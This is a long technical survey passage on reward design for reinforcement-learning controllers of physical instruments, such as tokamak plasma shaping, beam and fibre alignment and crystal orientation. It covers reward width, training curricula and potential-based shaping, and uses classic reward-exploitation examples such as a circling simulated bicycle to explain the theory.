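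Some measurements of progress are precise but misleading. *Optimisation of the Accelerator Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated beamline in which the controller should bring as many particles as possible to the far end. Simpler rewards, such as the number of particles still in the beam at the current point, failed. The paper attributes this to the "non-greedy nature of beamline effects", meaning that the setting with the best immediate result is not always the best for the whole beamline. For example, a magnet setting might keep nearly every particle at one point but send the beam onwards in a shape that hits the wall later. The researchers replaced the count with a reward that also penalised losing particles along the way and losing all of them before the end.

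### When getting closer is the wrong move

Distance to the target is a good guide when reducing it also leaves the controller with fewer moves to make. This is usually true when the robot can turn the crystal freely in any direction, but not when an obstacle blocks the direct route. The controller may then reach a local optimum, a position from which every small change lowers the reward even though a much better position exists elsewhere.

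Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, demonstrated this in a simulated maze. A point had 50 steps to reach a goal, observing only its own coordinates and the goal's. The reward was 1 if the point ended the episode close enough to the goal, and otherwise minus its final distance from the goal. They trained it with PPO, the algorithm used for the lenses. It consistently learned to enter a corridor at the top of the maze and stay there, and in five training runs it never reached the goal. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze failed for the same reason. The wall between the arms of the U created a local optimum that training could not escape.

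A progress reward would not have avoided the trap. Without discounting, the progress rewards in an episode add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. The reward in the maze was the negative of the final distance. For a given start and goal, the two differ by a constant, so they rank all unsuccessful episodes in the same order. A progress reward gives earlier feedback on each move, but that feedback still favours the corridor.

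The trapped policies were not reward hacking, because reaching the goal would have earned more than staying in the corridor. Unlike on the tokamak, more of the same training would not have helped. It would only have made the policies more likely to stay in the corridor, when they needed an incentive to explore elsewhere.

Sparse rewards also did poorly, though better than the distance reward, which never succeeded. On the point maze, hindsight relabelling found the goal in only one of five runs, as did a method that adds a curiosity bonus for unexpected observations. On the robot maze, the curiosity method succeeded in two of five runs, while relabelling eventually found the goal in three but never reached a high level of performance. In a straight corridor, however, Trott and colleagues found that distance was a good shaped reward, so whether it helped depended on the layout.

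A distance reward can also trap a learner even when there is no obstacle. In another of their tests, a controller moved around a 13 by 13 grid, switching pixels on or off to reproduce a given picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. The controller can fix one pixel at a time, so this number never has to rise. But early in training it switches pixels almost at random, and most of those changes are mistakes. If the picture has 20 lit pixels out of 169, for example, switching on a random pixel of an empty grid is wrong 88% of the time. The controller quickly learned not to switch pixels at all and made no progress after that. DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored past experience and keeps trying random actions, gradually learned the same task when it received a reward at every step.

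An instrument could produce the same pattern. Once a beam is fairly well aligned, most random moves of several motors make it worse. Random moves then receive a negative progress reward on average, while standing still receives zero, so an untrained controller might learn to stop moving. A step penalty would at least give standing still a negative reward. This may be a reason to combine it with a progress reward, but neither the crystal study nor the lens study tested that.

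To remedy this, Trott and colleagues run each task twice with the same policy, start and goal. If a run misses the goal, it loses reward for ending closer to the other run's end point than to the goal. Training also leaves out the run that ended closer to the goal, unless it succeeded or the two runs ended near each other. This pushes the policy away from places where its runs tend to end up. The method solved both mazes, but in long U-shaped mazes it worked only with a carefully chosen limit on how near the two end points had to be for both runs to be used. It also requires control over the start and goal of each episode, which is difficult with instruments that can't reliably return to a setting, although Trott and colleagues found that it still worked when the two runs started from different positions.

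Symmetry causes a different problem on optical instruments. A lens too close to the sensor can give much the same blurred image as one too far away, so a single image doesn't show which way to move. Burkhardt and colleagues note that a controller must sometimes step in the wrong direction to resolve such a symmetry. Their progress reward subtracts an amount for that step but, without discounting, adds the same amount back when the controller reverses it, so the detour doesn't reduce the total reward. The step penalty instead subtracts 1 for each of the two steps.

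Rewarding progress by the true distance to the target still leaves some ambiguity, because the controller acts on what it observes, not on the distance. Oppliger and colleagues took a policy that had learned to find one kind of axis in simple cubic crystals and ran it on simulated face-centred cubic crystals, whose atoms are arranged differently. It went to a different kind of axis about 78% of the time. On body-centred cubic crystals, it chose a wrong kind almost every time. The reward had been accurate throughout training, but the policy had learned to follow visual features that lead elsewhere in other crystals. Training on a mixture of all three types corrected this.

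The measured signal may also be flat far from the target, so that it gives the controller no direction. Suppose the reference image is a row of 50 pixels, bright from pixel 21 to pixel 30. If the current image is bright from pixel 1 to pixel 10, 20 pixels are wrong. Moving the bright patch four pixels closer still leaves 20 wrong pixels, so a progress reward based on this count is zero. The count falls only once the two patches begin to overlap. Until then, the controller searches at random, as it would with a sparse reward.

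Fibre coupling has the same difficulty. Richtmann and colleagues measured how the power fell as they moved each motor away from its best position, and fitted a bell curve to each result. In this model, moving the most sensitive motor about 36,000 steps, or six of the largest permitted moves, reduces the transmitted power from 92% to about 1%, which is less than the measurement error of 2%. If all four motors are off, each needs to be only half as far from its best position to cause the same loss. The curve has a single peak, so more power reliably means better alignment wherever there is enough light to measure. Richtmann and colleagues left beams with several local maxima to future work.

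They kept the controller out of the flat region. If the power fell below 5%, the episode ended and a separate routine moved the motors until enough light returned. The controller therefore learned only to improve a weak signal, and they list starting from no power as an open problem that may require more sensors.

*A Framework for Closed-Loop Robotic Assembly, Alignment and Self-Recovery* (Choi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses extra sensors in this way to build a laser, though without reinforcement learning. Shifts of less than a millimetre can extinguish the optical signal, so overhead cameras first guide each component to roughly the right place. Once the beam reaches a detection camera, the robot uses the beam's position to make fine adjustments.

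## How steep should a dense reward be?

A designer who can measure the distance to the target must still decide how much to reward each improvement. A progress reward gives the same amount for every millimetre of progress. Many plasma controllers learn instead from a reward that is 1 on target and falls along a curve towards 0 as the error grows. A gentle curve still separates helpful moves from harmful ones far from the target, but it adds little for the last millimetre. A steep curve adds much more for the last millimetre but is almost flat further out. Tracey and colleagues measured this trade-off by training controllers for the TCV tokamak with the same curve at different widths.

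### Wide and narrow settings

The TCV controller shapes the ring of plasma by sending voltages to 19 coil circuits 10,000 times a second. The plasma boundary is the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself, and the designer specifies it as 32 points on a vertical cross-section of the ring. In a diverted plasma, the boundary runs through an X-point, a place on that cross-section where the magnetic field in the plane is zero and the surfaces cross in an X.

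Each requirement, such as the boundary's shape or an X-point's position, has its own component reward. The designer chooses two errors, called "good" and "bad", and the component for an error e is

r = 2 / (1 + 19ˣ), where x = (e − good) / (bad − good)

Any value above 1 counts as 1, so the component is 1 at or below the good error. It is 0.1 at the bad error, and between the two it follows the lower half of an S-shaped curve, which is steepest at the good error and then levels off. The paper's scaling formula swaps these two values, but the text and a footnote make the intended direction clear. Another formula combines the components into one number that depends mostly on the worst component.

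Tracey and colleagues compared a wide setting (good 0.005, bad 0.05), which came from an earlier project on TCV, with a narrow one (good 0, bad 0.025). They don't give the units, but metres fit best. One of their tables lists a boundary error of 0.0110 without a unit, and another gives errors of about 1 cm for similar controllers. In metres, the two settings produce these rewards:

| Error | Wide setting | Narrow setting |
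|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 cm | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 10 cm | 0.004 | 0.00002 |

Cutting an error from 0.5 to 0.2 cm adds 0.17 to the narrow reward and nothing to the wide one. Far from the target, a move from 10 cm to 9 cm adds about 0.004 to the wide reward but only about 0.00003 to the narrow one. If the designer kept the good error at 1 cm and moved the bad error ever closer to it, the curve would become a step, worth 1 inside 1 cm and 0 outside. That is a sparse reward for each moment spent on target, so with a very steep dense reward the agent again waits a long time for its first success.

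### Holding a plasma in place

In the simpler of two simulated tasks, the plasma started close to the required shape and the controller had to keep it there. Tracey and colleagues trained five policies with each reward and reported average errors with 95% confidence intervals. The boundary error was 0.567 ± 0.221 cm with the wide reward and 0.201 ± 0.057 cm with the narrow one, a reduction of 65%. The narrow reward did not visibly worsen the error in the plasma current, which was 0.353 ± 0.221% with the wide reward and 0.238 ± 0.076% with the narrow one.

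The reward curve may explain the difference. The wide reward reaches its maximum at 0.5 cm, close to the error its policies reached. Reducing the error from 0.567 to 0.201 cm would raise the wide component only from 0.98 to 1, but the narrow one from 0.68 to 0.88. These reward values are rough because the reported error is an average over many boundary points and moments.

A third group of policies trained on a reward that tightened gradually, to make exploration easy at first and require accuracy later. The good error stayed at 0 while the bad error shrank from 0.1 to 0.025 over 6 million updates, about the first 60% of training. The boundary error was 0.490 ± 0.196 cm, not clearly better than with the wide reward and much worse than with the narrow reward used from the start. This schedule never had a flat region below 0.5 cm, so removing that region was not enough to produce an accurate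 policy.

### Forming a snowflake

The harder task was to form a snowflake, a plasma configuration with two X-points close together and six arms of magnetic field around them. The controller had to establish the two X-points some distance apart and then bring them together. Tracey and colleagues again trained five policies in each group, this time changing the width of the X-point component.

| X-point reward | X-point error (cm) | Boundary error (cm) | Current error (%) |
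|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Wide, then more training on wide | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Wide, then narrow | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |
| Narrow from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |

Switching from the wide reward to the narrow one cut the X-point error by 57%. Extra training time alone doesn't explain this improvement, because the group that trained longer without switching only got its X-point error down to 0.541 cm, close to the 0.5 cm at which the wide component reaches its maximum. That group's boundary and current errors were slightly lower than those of the group that switched, so the switch may have traded some accuracy there for better X-points, but the differences are too small to be sure.

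The narrow reward did badly when used from the start. Its interval for the X-point error overlaps with the wide reward's, so this error alone would be weak evidence of failure. But the boundary and current errors are much larger, and when Tracey and colleagues examined the policies' behavior, they found that most could not bring the second X-point to the right place.

The narrow reward worked for holding a plasma because the controller started where the curve was steep. In the snowflake task, the controller first had to learn to create a second X-point. An early attempt might put that X-point 10 cm from its target, where the narrow component is practically zero and a slightly better attempt earns almost no extra reward. The merged reward stayed close to this worst component, so progress on the boundary, which might have helped the controller find the right configuration, barely raised it.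 With the wide reward, the policies first learned to form the snowflake, and by the time the reward narrowed, they were close enough to the target to benefit from it.

The width of a reward therefore has to suit the errors the controller makes while learning. The final error the designer would accept is a poor guide by itself. A narrow curve can work from the start if the instrument begins each episode nearly aligned.

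### Changing the reward during training

Both the gradual schedule and the two-stage method began with a wide reward and ended with a narrow one, but only the two-stage method worked well. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the schedule disrupted the learner's estimates of returns. A policy that held the boundary error at 1 cm throughout training would earn 0.85 per step at the start of the schedule but only 0.47 by the end. The learner also reused stored steps from earlier in training without recalculating their rewards, so it learned from conflicting rewards for the same state until the old steps dropped out of storage.

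Tracey and colleagues' other explanation is that the learner tried fewer random variations as training went on, so it was less able to adapt when the reward became more demanding. This may matter more than the conflicting estimates, since the reward stayed fixed for the last 40% of training and the policies still didn't catch up. They didn't test the two explanations separately.

The schedule also could not help much on that task, because an easy reward early in training helps a controller find the target, and the plasma already started there. The snowflake would have been a better test, but Tracey and colleagues did not report a gradual schedule for it. Their results therefore don't establish that one switch is better than a gradual change. On other instruments, gradual changes did help when the final requirement was too hard at first. For the lenses, the success threshold tightened only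 after repeated successes, and for the optical fibre, the power goal rose during training.

The size of the change also matters. Tracey and colleagues took a policy that could form a diverted plasma, moved the target downwards and continued training. For a shift of 2 cm, this was much faster than training a new policy. For 10 cm it helped in two runs out of three, and for 20 cm it was worse than starting again. Before any further training, the old policy had a boundary error of 0.78 cm on the smallest shift and 4.9 cm on the largest. An existing policy seems to be a useful starting point if it already does reasonably well under the new reward, but it can hinder training if it fails under that reward.

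Another possibility is to change where episodes begin. On the same diverted-plasma task, Tracey and colleagues split the long episode into three parts and started some copies of the simulator at the beginning of each part. Training reached a reward of 96 out of 100 in about 10 hours, compared with 40 hours for full-length episodes. Since some episodes then start close to the later shapes, a narrow reward might be usable from the start of training. They did not report testing a narrow reward with these starting points.

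The idea of starting with an easy reward and finishing with a strict one is older. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, trained a simulated robot arm on a dense reward for a preset number of episodes and then switched to a sparse one. In the first of their two tasks, the arm had to reach a block. The dense reward was 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance to the block in metres, and was set to 1 within 3 cm. This curve is gentle, with a reward of 0.24 even at 10 cm. The sparse reward was 1 when the gripper touched the block and 0 otherwise.

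They switched because the dense reward was inaccurate. A neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera, with an average error of about 1.4 cm, and the dense reward inherited that error. Touch gave a reliable signal. When Luo and colleagues turned the camera by 10° without recalibrating the network, policies trained only on the sparse reward succeeded in 33% of tests, while those that switched still succeeded in nearly all of them. Policies trained only on the dense reward also did worse than those that switched, with average returns of roughly 105 against about 175.

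The second task was to grasp the block and lift it. Policies succeeded in 60% of tests when trained only on the sparse reward, 65% when trained only on the dense one, and 99% when switched from the dense reward to the sparse one. The sparse reward for lifting also rewarded touching and grasping the block, so policies still had some guidance after the switch. Luo and colleagues used only three training runs per method and did not test the policies on a real arm.

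The two-stage method therefore solved different problems in the two studies. On the robot, the second reward corrected a bias in the first. In the tokamak simulator, both rewards used exact errors, and the second gave more reward for small improvements. If a designer narrowed a reward based on the robot's camera instead of switching to touch, the policy would learn to reach the wrong place more precisely. A steeper curve also magnifies random measurement errors. At its steepest, the narrow TCV curve changes the reward by about 0.06 for a 1 mm measurement error, nearly twice as much as the wide curve does.

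### What happened on the real tokamak

Tracey and colleagues then ran some of the policies on TCV itself. The table compares each result with a simulation of the same policy, using the boundary error for the holding task and the X-point error for the snowflake, both in centimetres.

| Task and controller | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Holding, earlier project | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Holding, wide reward with updated software | 0.350 | 0.698 |
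| Holding, narrow reward with updated software | 0.178 | 0.863 |
| Snowflake, earlier project | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| Snowflake, reward shaped for X-point accuracy | 0.27 | 1.74 |

On the holding task, the narrow reward halved the error in simulation, but on TCV its policy did worse than the wide-reward policy. Its error was low at first and grew during the discharge. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance, which was near the edge of the range used in training, may have affected the narrow-reward policy more. With one discharge per controller, the difference could also be chance. The researchers concluded that reducing the error further in simulation would help little on this task until the simulator matched the tokamak better.

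The snowflake result looks better for reward shaping, but vertical oscillations grew until the controller lost the plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over. Before that, the controller formed two X-points 34 cm apart and brought them to the requested distance of 6.7 cm. The average X-point error over this period was about 52% lower than in the earlier project according to the tabulated values, although the paper's text gives 59.7%.

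The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the training software had changed since the earlier project. On the holding task, the updated software reduced the error on TCV by 42% without a narrower reward. The software may also explain some of the improvement in the snowflake, but Tracey and colleagues did not train a snowflake policy with the new software and a wide reward and run it on TCV.

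### Other tokamaks, other curves

Later controllers on other tokamaks show that accuracies of about a centimetre are possible without a narrow reward curve. None of these projects compared different widths, so we can't tell from their results which width is best.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, used the TCV curve on DIII-D, a larger tokamak, with a good error of 0 and a bad error of 8 cm. This range is wider than either TCV setting, even though the controller took over when the plasma was already near its target, where the narrow reward had done best in simulation. Training episodes ended if the error exceeded 16 cm, so the learner spent little time on the flattest part of the curve. Over 11 discharges, one of the controllers kept the average boundary error below 1.2 cm in most cases.

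The controller's vertical X-point error was larger, at around 4 cm. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the remaining inaccuracy mainly to differences between the simulator and the tokamak. Their results support this. An earlier pair of controllers had drifted further from the target as heating raised the plasma pressure. The researchers changed how the simulator represented the plasma's temperature and density during training, and the new controllers did not show this drift. They describe the same reward curve for both sets of controllers.

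A reward can also use a different curve for each quantity. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a compact tokamak in China. For the plasma current, they used the TCV curve with a good error of 0 and a bad error of 15% of the target. They wanted the reward to guide the controller even at large errors, because the current changes slowly and can be far off when the controller takes over. For the plasma's position, they used a full S-shaped curve, which stays high for small errors and then drops quickly. It is 0.95 at zero error, 0.5 at half the chosen limit and 0.05 at the limit. The limit was 15% for the radial position and 5 cm for the vertical position, where errors are more dangerous.

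This S-shaped curve is only about a fifth as steep near zero error as the TCV curve with the same limit, but it still produced accurate control. In a comparison of two discharges, the average radial error was 5 mm with the learned controller and 16 mm with the tokamak's conventional one. The average current errors were almost equal, at about 6 kiloamperes, though the learned controller had the larger peak error. The discharges did not test the stricter vertical limit, because Guo and colleagues left fast vertical control to a conventional feedback loop.

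On the same tokamak, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a progress reward based on the vertical error, which avoided the need to choose a width. A millimetre of progress earns the same reward when the error is 5 cm as when it is 5 mm. The controller ran in more than ten discharges. In the seven that the researchers analysed as representative, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, similar to the conventional controller's, and it drove the coils less hard.

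In simulation, the policy still left a small offset from its target. Xing and colleagues reduced the offset by giving the controller its accumulated error, much as Tracey and colleagues had done for the plasma current. An error measure that gives more weight to longer-lasting errors fell by 78%. As on TCV, accuracy improved without a steeper reward.

All three of these projects started with a plasma close to the target. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, took on a task more like the snowflake, in a simulation of the EAST tokamak in China. Their controller starts with a small round plasma, raises its current and density, and forms two X-points. It handles many different targets without retraining. Each component of the reward is

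r = 1 / (1 + (d/w)²)

where d is the error and w is the error at which the component falls to one half. For the position of an X-point, w is 30 cm. An episode ends if the X-point of a diverted plasma is more than 20 cm from its target, so within the permitted range this component never falls below 0.69.

A curve this gentle leaves the controller free to explore, but it also gives a fairly high reward for a stable plasma without X-points. Adishchev and colleagues therefore added 1 to the reward at every step after the controller had established a diverted plasma. In 1,024 test scenarios, the controller formed a diverted plasma in 86% and kept it until the end in 58%. The failures were concentrated at high currents, where some of the targets may be physically impossible.

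Accuracy was poor by comparison, with X-point errors of about 8 cm. The component already scores 0.93 at that error, so perfect placement would add only 0.07. Adishchev and colleagues expect tighter settings and longer training to improve accuracy. The snowflake experiment suggests tightening the settings after the controller has learned to form the X-points.

Their formula could also reduce the conflict between exploration and accuracy, because it levels off much more slowly than the TCV curve and so can be steep near the target without being almost flat 10 cm away. If w were 1 cm, the reward would be 0.8 at an error of 0.5 cm and 0.5 at 1 cm, similar to the narrow TCV setting. At 10 cm it would be about 0.01, more than twice the value with the wide setting, and moving 1 cm closer would add about 0.002, some 70 times more than with the narrow setting. None of these projects tested such a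 curve.

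## Which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged?

On the tokamaks, the task was to keep the error small, so a reward for small errors could not conflict with it. Other tasks end when the instrument reaches a goal, and designers add rewards for partial success. The controller can then earn more from the added rewards than from reaching the goal, as happened in the 1990s with a simulated bicycle and a simulated soccer player. A theorem from 1999 describes which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

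### The circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer player

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account of the fault in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Later retellings differ. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024), for example, attribute the circling to a bonus for balancing.

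*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer-playing agent that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Each touch earned the reward again, so many small touches could be worth more than a goal.

The motorised stage had the same fault when each advance earned +1 and retreats had no penalty. Moving back and forth for 20 steps earned 10, as much as going straight to the target. A time limit of 40 steps would double the reward for moving back and forth but leave the reward for going straight to the target unchanged.

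A terminal bonus does not fully solve the problem. With a bonus of 100, the straight run earns 110, but a controller that makes five unnecessary retreats and still arrives on the twentieth step earns 115, because it has made 15 forward moves instead of ten. The best policy now reaches the target as late as possible. Klassen gives a similar example with no time limit or discounting, in which every move loses 1, every forward move earns an extra 3 and the goal is worth 100. A forward move followed by a retreat earns a net 1, so one more round trip before reaching the goal always raises the return, however large the bonus.

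### Rewarding a change in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The learner receives F in addition to the original reward, or base reward. Under conditions described below, any policy that is best for the base reward is also best for the sum, and vice versa. This holds for any choice of Φ.

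The proof relies on a cancellation. Suppose an episode passes through four states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Both Φ₁ and Φ₂ appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they drop out. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In an episode of N steps with base return G, the shaped return is therefore

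G′ = G + γᴺΦ_N − Φ₀

The controller does not choose its starting state, so subtracting Φ₀ affects all policies equally. If the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, γᴺΦ_N shrinks to zero. If the episode ends, the designer can set the final potential to zero. In either case, G′ differs from G only by a constant, so the two returns rank policies in the same order.

If the stage's potential is its position and γ is 0.99, moving from 0 to 1 earns 0.99. Moving back earns −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing. For the soccer player, the potential could be 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise. The penalty for losing the ball would then equal the reward for winning it, apart from discounting, which the γ in the formula offsets.

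The cancellation holds for any policy. As Klassen notes, shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount in a given state, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the exact optimum. The cancellation also holds when the controller cannot observe the potential. For example, a simulator can compute the potential from a crystal's true angle while the controller receives only the diffraction pattern.

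Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the task, any change to the base reward other than adding a potential-based term or multiplying by a positive constant may make a worse policy look best. A shaping term that lacks the potential form is therefore unsafe in general but may be harmless on a particular instrument. On the stage, a discount factor of 0.99 makes the free retreats harmless when the bonus is 100. The straight run then earns about 100.9, and the run that arrives on the twentieth step earns about 96.1, because the delay reduces the discounted bonus by more than the extra forward moves add. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies.

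### Time limits and a missing discount factor

Most instrument episodes have a time limit, and the controller can influence where the instrument is when time runs out. If the potential there is not zero, the term γᴺΦ_N rewards some final states more than others. Suppose the base reward is 1 for reaching a target at position 10, the potential is the position, and there is no discounting. A controller on the stage has reached position 9 with one step left. It can stop there or try to cross a sticky patch, which gets it to the target half the time and otherwise sends it back to 0. Stopping gives the whole episode a return of 9, while trying gives ½ × (1 + 10) = 5.5 on average, so the best policy under the shaped reward never reaches the target.

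Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the solution of setting the potential to zero at the last step of every episode, however the episode ends. Stopping at position 9 then earns 0 in total and trying earns 0.5, as under the base reward alone. The table shows the effect on the shaping rewards, excluding any base reward, for three behaviours on the stage. It uses minus the distance to the target as the potential and no discounting.

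| Behaviour over at most 20 steps | +1 per advance, retreat free | Potential-based, last potential kept | Potential-based, last potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standing still at 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Back and forth between 0 and 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

In the last column, a stage that never moved receives 10 when time runs out. This makes the shaping neutral, because every behaviour gets the same total shaping reward and only the base reward can distinguish them. The guidance comes from when the rewards arrive. The straight run receives +1 for each move, while the motionless stage receives a single reward after 20 steps. A learner that does not observe the time cannot predict that single reward, which may make its estimates noisier.

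When γ is 1, Klassen's version of the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state, after which it collects no more reward, and the potential must be zero in that state. A time limit ensures that every policy reaches an end state. Without one, a controller that circles forever has no well-defined total return.

Designers sometimes leave γ out of the formula and reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the ordinary progress reward, even though the learner discounts. On the stage, a move forward then earns +1 and the move back loses only 0.99 after discounting, so each round trip gains 0.01. Repeating the round trip forever earns about 0.5 in total, while the straight run earns about 9.6, so the loophole is too small to make a controller that has learned to reach the target switch to round trips.

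### The potential as a first guess

The theorem holds for any potential, including useless ones, so a designer still has to choose a good one. Klassen's slides suggest approximating the optimal value of each state, which is the return the best policy would earn from there. With a step penalty of −1 on the stage and no discounting, that value is minus the distance to the target. If it is used as the potential, a forward move earns −1 + 1 = 0, standing still earns −1, and a retreat earns −2. The learner can then identify the best action from the immediate reward, without estimating distant consequences.

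Ng and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and the goal was in the opposite corner from the start. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They assumed that each attempted move would make about 0.8 units of progress, so they estimated the value of a position as minus the number of rows and columns left to cross, divided by 0.8. They used this estimate as one potential and half of it as another.

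In a second test, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal alone would be a poor potential here because a learner that skips the flags can be close to the goal with most of the task still to do. The experimenters used

Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals already reached and t is the estimated number of steps for a direct journey to the goal. If t is 40, for example, the potential rises by 8 with each flag. Forbes and colleagues report that shaping improved the rate at which the agent learned to visit a series of goals.

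Many instrument tasks also have ordered steps, such as finding a signal before maximising it. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, build this order into the potential. They write the requirement in a formal logic and convert it to an automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. Rewarding only the final stage would make rewards sparse, so they derive a potential from the diagram's structure. They apply the method to models of room temperature, road traffic and a BMW 320i car.

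A Q-learning program's initial estimates can supply the same guidance as potential-based shaping. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learning programs. One starts with ordinary estimates and receives the shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its initial estimate for each action is higher by Φ(s), the potential of the state. Given the same experience, both programs change their estimates by the same amount after every step.

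One update on the stage shows why. Let γ be 0.99 and the potential be minus the distance, and suppose each learner replaces its old estimate completely. The base reward for moving from position 0 to position 1 is 0. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, so its estimate rises by 1.09. The unshaped learner starts with the potentials as its estimates, so it replaces −10 with 0.99 × (−9) = −8.91, also a rise of 1.09. The two learners' estimates in any state differ by that state's potential, which is the same for every action. A program that chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state therefore behaves identically in both cases.

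This equivalence also explains Koenig's finding about sparse rewards, that a learner explores as well with a step penalty and initial estimates of 0 as with a discounted goal reward of 1 and initial estimates of 1. Starting at 1 is equivalent to shaping with a potential of 1 everywhere except the target, where it is 0. With γ at 0.99, this shaping puts a small penalty on every step except the last, changing each ordinary step's reward from 0 to −0.01 and the final step's reward from 1 to 0. If only arrival ends an episode, the shaped and unshaped rewards rank all policies in the same order.

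A badly chosen potential can make exploration worse, as Wiewiora points out, because it can have the same effect as initial estimates that are too low. Suppose a stage starts 200 positions from its target, with a goal reward of 1, a discount factor γ of 0.99, and a potential of minus the distance. This potential has the same effect as initial estimates around −200, which are far too low because the true values lie between 0 and 1. If the learner happens to step back first, its shaping reward is 0.99 × (−201) + 200 = 1.01. The retreat then looks better than the untried move forward, so a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate repeats it. Every retreat from more than 99 positions away earns a positive shaping reward. The best policy is still to go to the target, but this learner may never discover that.

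Wiewiora therefore suggests setting the initial estimates directly when there are few enough states to list. This is harder with camera images or continuous motor positions, where a neural network has to represent the estimates, so shaping rewards may still be useful there.

### Bonuses that depend on what happened before

Some shaping rewards depend on more than the current and next states. A curiosity bonus, for example, falls as the learner becomes familiar with a place. Such bonuses can also distract a controller. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which a learner given a curiosity bonus kept watching a screen of random images because it could never learn to predict them. A noisy detector could distract an instrument's controller in the same way.

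Designers often reduce such a bonus until the unwanted behaviour disappears, but this weakens its guidance and does not ensure that the best policy stays the same. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting arbitrary bonuses into potentials that depend on actions. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode. Behboudian and colleagues instead fade the bonus to zero during training. This leaves the best policy unchanged because the final stage of training uses only the base reward, but the controller then loses the bonus's guidance.

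Forbes and colleagues instead pay the bonus as usual and take it all back on the last step. If F₀ is the first step's bonus and the episode has N steps, the last step's bonus is replaced by

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing by powers of γ cancels the discounting of the last step, so the discounted total is zero. The best policy stays the same as long as each bonus depends only on what the controller has already done. Common curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but empowerment, which rewards a controller for keeping many future options open, does not.

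The drawback is that the deduction grows quickly with episode length. If γ is 0.99 and the bonus is 1 per step, the deduction is about 64 for an episode of 50 steps and about 2.3 million for one of 1,000. Even moderate deductions can make the learner temporarily treat states late in an episode as bad. One version of the method subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected deduction is zero.

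Their more general method, generalised reward matching, lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus. Taking it back after ten steps, for example, would require deducting only 1.11 times the bonus. Taking it back immediately would cancel it and leave no guidance. In two small simulated worlds, both methods stopped the learner from settling on a worse policy, and it learned faster with some versions of the general method than with the original curiosity bonus.

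### Can the lens reward be exploited?

Burkhardt and colleagues rewarded their lens controllers for reducing the difference between the sensor's image and a reference image. They call this a potential-based reward and note that its sum telescopes when γ is 1. However, their training objective uses a γ below 1, and the reward formula omits γ. They also used no base reward, so the theorem's guarantee that shaping leaves the base reward's best policy unchanged does not apply.

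With γ at 1, the return depends only on the initial and final image differences, so the reward doesn't encourage speed. The reward is useful on its own because it includes the final difference. If the designer set the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires for episodes with a time limit, that difference would drop out, all policies would earn the same return, and the controller would have nothing to learn.

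Discounting adds some urgency. Let D₀ be the initial image difference and D₁ to D_N the differences after each step. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

return = D₀ − [(1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᴺ⁻²D_{N−1}) + γᴺ⁻¹D_N]

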